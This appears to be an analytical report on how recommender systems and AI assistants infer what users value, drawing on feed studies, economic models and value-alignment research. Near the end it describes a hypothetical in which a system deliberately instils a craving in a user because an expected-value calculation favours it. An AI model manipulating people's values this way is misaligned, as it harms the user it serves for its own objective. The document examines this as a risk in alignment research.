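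An observer might also look at how a decision came about. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who decides to stay in the game. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. If she were a computer program, a programmer could check whether it used the cards or the opponent's manner. But the programmer would have to be sure that the parts of the program represented what their labels suggested, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

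People also disagree about which assumptions to make. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people's answers changed with the order of the questions. So someone who programs a system to distinguish Leo's values from his mistakes will build in some of her own culture's views about what counts as a mistake.

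### A user with two systems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens when a well-meaning company makes the wrong assumption. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. A host who refills a bowl of salad is much less likely to make this mistake.

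In their model, each user has an impulsive system and a reflective one. Whenever a video appeals to Leo's impulsive system, he goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise his reflective system decides whether he continues. On reflection, Leo enjoys the videos for a while and then has had enough. The company wants him to be happy, but it can observe only how much he watches.

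Let p be the chance that a video hooks his impulsive system, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness. Let q be the chance, after each video, that his reflective system is still interested. Each video is worth v to him on average while the interest lasts, and W is what he could have got from doing something else. The average number of videos he watches is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and their total value to him is

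S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the time when he wants to be on the app. The part with p covers the time after that, when he gets nothing from the videos and loses W on each. He also uses his reflective system to decide whether to open the app, and he stays away if he expects S to be negative.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so Leo wants to watch five videos on average. The company then tries increasingly moreish videos.

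| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Value to Leo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Each change looks like a success to the company until Leo suddenly deletes the app. If the company had looked for the longest session, it would have stopped at ten videos, just before he left, when the app was worth nothing to him.

The company might instead have made the videos better. If q rises to 0.875 and nothing hooks him, Leo watches eight videos because he wants to, and they are worth 8 to him. He also watches eight when p is 0.75, but then they are worth only 2. So the company can't tell from the length of the session whether it has made videos he wants to watch or videos that hook him.

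Moreish videos aren't always bad for Leo. Suppose that raising p by 0.1 also makes each video worth 0.08 more. The value to him then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5. A company that measured only viewing would keep raising p to about 0.9, when he would watch nearly 14 videos and again get nothing out of them.

The company in this model harms Leo because it treats what he does as what he wants. A well-meaning friend who rearranged his feed using the same data would make the same mistake. Many people blame the advertising business for feeds that users regret, and it may well deserve some of the blame, but the company in this model causes harm without having any interest in advertising.

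In the model, Leo's reflective system controls whether he opens the app, so his visits are better evidence of what he wants on reflection than the length of his sessions. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner likewise revealed more by booking a vegetarian restaurant than by what she ate. Visits are still imperfect evidence, since Leo might stay away because the videos are dull or because he can't stop watching once he starts.

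Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective system's preferences are the person's actual ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If Leo thinks of the hours after midnight as the only ones that are his own, the second part of S shouldn't count against the app. The model also doesn't include an ideal Leo has of himself. His reflective system has a preference for a certain number of videos, but may have none about what sort of person watches them.

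### What happens in real feeds

Kleinberg and colleagues show that what people engage with can differ from what they value, and researchers have since measured the difference. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that the site's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

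People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less than the recent ones, by 0.18. Those political posts were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. The algorithm's choices in general also contained more hostility towards the other political side and left people feeling worse about that side. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted overall and a misleading one for politics, where people often react to things they dislike.

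Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with people's values rather than with their opinions of particular posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X. They used each participant's own answers to determine how that person ranked 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security, that psychologists have tested in many cultures. They then used a language model trained on human judgements to score each post for the values it expressed.

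Epstein and colleagues then measured how well the two orders matched. A score of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. Posts from the accounts people followed scored 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts scored −0.15. The algorithm tended to promote posts about following rules, security and tradition, and to hold back posts about caring and dependability.

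| Compared with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts people reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts people liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts people replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, Democrats again scored clearly below zero (−0.20), but Republicans scored slightly above it (0.04). The feed therefore doesn't work against the values of every user.

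The lower rows of the table matter most for anyone who infers values from behaviour. What people follow, like and repost fits what they say they value fairly well, but what they reply to doesn't. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the reactions that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts that offend them and the algorithm then shows them more, they will have more such posts to reply to.

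Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether this loop causes the mismatch. Their figures for people's own reactions come from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, so the figures for replies rest on few cases. But if their explanation is right, people who reply may be acting on their values rather than failing to live up to them. A woman who values caring and writes a furious answer to a cruel post is acting on that value, but the algorithm wrongly treats her answer as a sign that she wants to see more cruel posts.

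Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked people about their ideal feed, which is closer to Ruth's case. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 a minute to scroll through eight posts and react naturally. They then showed the participants eight similar posts and asked them to divide ten coins according to how much they would like to see such content in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone reacted to a low-quality news post but gave that kind of post at most one coin.

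Of the 38 people who passed the earlier checks, 34 showed a gap, though a single careless tap was enough to produce one. Kim and colleagues then interviewed 20 of the 34, who had reacted to poor sources about as often as to good ones but had given the good ones many more coins.

Each of the 20 people then arranged a feed for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds resembled a popularity-ranked feed less than random selections of the same posts did. Most people put accuracy and balance first. One placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of story.

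Kim and colleagues used imaginary users so that people would feel less pressure to make themselves look good, but people may want a stranger to read balanced reporting without wanting it for themselves. Milli and colleagues had people rate posts for their own feeds, and the result was quite different. Ranking posts by those ratings reduced anger and hostility, but mainly because posts from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and people might have welcomed politer posts from their opponents if there had been any.

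Two of Kim's participants wanted to make an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, so they ended up with something much like the popularity ranking. Their ideal was clear enough, but they lacked the knowledge to carry it out, so a system that copied their choices would not have reflected it.

### Asking about values

Designers who don't trust engagement can ask people what they would ideally like to see, as Khambatta and colleagues did. But nobody will answer a question about every post, so a system has to predict most answers from the few that people give. Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already do this to a small extent, and that it can make users more likely to stay.

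A designer can also ask about values once and apply the answers to everything. For *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers had people fill in a 57-item questionnaire about the same 19 values, then reordered posts from each person's feed to match the answers. They showed people the original and reordered feeds side by side and asked which contained more of a particular value. This is a good test of whether the method finds the right posts, but not of whether people are better off with them.

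Leo's answers might not help much either. He may rank pleasure near the top and health just below it, but that ranking doesn't settle whether he should watch another video at midnight. To apply his values, a system needs information about how he weighs them against each other on a weekday when he is tired.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences come from this weighing. In their three-step account, Leo judges each option by several standards, such as how restful and how funny it is, weighs those judgements together if he can, and then acts. His preference for another video is the result. Someone who knew only that preference couldn't predict what he would want on holiday, but they might predict it quite well if they knew that he scrolls because it is the only quiet part of his day. They might also suggest a book, which could give him the same quiet.

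On this view, a preference is evidence about a person's values rather than the thing a system should try to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already use preferences this way when they train chatbots. The developers ask people which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful, and these people apply a standard rather than say what they want for themselves.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel compares six possible targets for what a system should aim at, and they would lead it to treat Leo differently. His instruction is "next video". His intention was to relax for ten minutes. His revealed preference is to go on until two. If he were rational and well informed, he might want to stop at midnight. Gabriel calls this an ideal preference, but this report counts it as an idealised one because it is hypothetical.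 Sleep may be in Leo's interests whatever he thinks about it. Gabriel favours the sixth target, values, which means that a system should do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider both Gabriel's answer and coherent extrapolated volition too abstract to implement. They propose that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which people would have to agree on. Such an assistant would admit when it didn't know what Leo wanted. When he faced a hard choice, it would help him understand his options without pretending that one was best. It would sometimes put his values ahead of his immediate requests, let those values change, and refuse to help him hurt anyone.

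This is sensible advice, and it describes fairly well how a considerate friend behaves. But most of the difficulty remains, because a good assistant still has to decide whether "next video" at one in the morning is a request to respect or a lapse to question. People who agree about what assistants are for can disagree about that.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that systems should represent values in a more structured way than a ranking of options, because a ranking mixes values with addiction, fashion and pressure from other people. A woman who puts her career before her friends has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or afraid of her father. Economists have tried to correct such rankings by excluding choices people make while misinformed or addicted. Like Kőszegi and Rabin, Edelman and colleagues think this requires assumptions that can't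 be drawn from choices alone.

They also describe how companies lose sight of users' values. A user wants to feel close to her friends, the feed records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Even a perfect model of the user would do little good if everyone further along this chain cared only about revenue.

Edelman and colleagues call their alternative "thick" models of value. These would record why someone cares about a thing and how it connects to other things she cares about. If a user asked for help with her health, a system might find out that she wanted energy and joy rather than the longest possible life. They admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical. They also want it to separate what most people would recognise as real values, such as love and responsibility, from mere tastes and addictions. That can be hard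 in cases like Ruth's, because her gossip looks like a taste but is also most of what she and her sister talk about.

The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, tests whether language models can identify the value behind a choice. The researchers show a model a user who repeatedly chooses formally worded options that avoid harm over casually worded options that are fair. They then swap the wording and ask the model to predict whether the user will choose by value or by style. On average, the nine models tested predicted a choice based on value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

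This is a poor result for anyone who hopes models will learn values from choices alone. But the models made no logical mistake, since the user's choices fitted both explanations equally well. The researchers decided which answer to count as right by assuming, as most people would, that someone cares more about avoiding harm than about formal wording.

### Taking people at their word

OpenAI relies more on what people ask for. Its Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave, and Edelman and colleagues class an earlier version with attempts to write values down as plain text. OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026, and it now puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest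 signal of what people value.

There are good reasons to rely on explicit instructions. An instruction is addressed to the system, so it requires less guesswork than a tap or a pause. If the system gets an instruction wrong, the person can correct it at once. Relying on instructions also protects people from a system that overrides their requests for their own good, which is the usual complaint about paternalism.

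But people still give instructions at particular moments. If Leo asks an assistant for ten more videos at one in the morning, he may be no more reflective than when he taps the screen. He might also have told the assistant on Sunday never to let him watch after midnight. The assistant then has to choose between the two instructions, as an economist has to choose between Ruth's plans on Sunday and her clicks on Wednesday. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for judgement here. Leo could make the choice easier by saying on Sunday what the assistant should do if he changes his mind, which would turn the instruction into a commitment device.

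Instructions also work badly for people who don't yet know what to ask for. Jane can't tell an assistant what she hopes to hear in a symphony. She can ask it to help her learn, but it would have to decide how long to keep playing music that bores her.

### Ideals that flatter, and systems that change them

Hanson would expect people to give a system the ideals that make them look good. If so, Ruth will ask for housing reports, ignore them, and blame the app for being dull. A designer can reduce this risk by making people give something up when they state an ideal. Kim's participants, for example, had only ten coins, so they couldn't ask for more of everything. But giving up a researcher's coins is a small sacrifice, and a designer would learn more by checking whether Ruth still had the housing reports switched on after a month.

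People sometimes state preferences that don't flatter them. Milli's participants could have sounded open-minded by claiming that they wanted to hear from their political opponents, but their ratings mostly removed those posts, which suggests that many of them were being frank. A feed can therefore follow people's sincere answers and still narrow what they see. In a Stanford HAI article, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein similarly warns that his team's browser extension, which reorders feeds by people's stated values, could end up only echoing their tastes.

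A system that serves people's ideals will also influence them. If Ruth's app shows her housing reports for a year because she asked for them, she may come to like them and, when asked again, say that she wants more. Her answer will seem to confirm that the reports suited her from the start, but she might have come to like chess problems just as much if the app had shown her those instead.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how a system could have a reason to change people deliberately. Suppose it could leave Leo alone, which would be worth 10 by his present values. It could instead make him crave something very easy to supply. It is 99 per cent sure that this craving would not be part of what he really values, in which case the result would be worth 9.5. But if the craving did count, satisfying it would be worth 100. The expected value of changing him is

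0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.4

so the system changes him, although it thinks this is almost certainly not what he wants. A system that aimed at his ideals could make the same calculation, and might find it easier to give him a modest ideal than to help him reach the one he has.

A rule against changing anyone's values would prevent a system from helping Jane. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people change their values in good ways, for instance by practising an art until they appreciate it, and that nobody has a satisfactory way to distinguish these changes from manipulation. A system that serves only a person's current values doesn't avoid the problem, because it may still change those values while trying to satisfy them.

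There is some evidence that feeds can change people in lasting ways. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) describes a study of nearly 5,000 users of X in which turning on the algorithmic feed seemed to make people's political opinions more conservative. The effect persisted after they switched back to a chronological feed. A feed designed to serve people's ideals, which this one was not, would have the same kind of access to its users.

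By Elster's test, a change that lasts after the old conditions return looks more like learning than adaptation. But it would be strange to conclude from this alone that these users had learned something from the feed. Judging by the experiments on the true self, many conservatives would say that they had learned from what they read, while many liberals would say that the feed had manipulated them.
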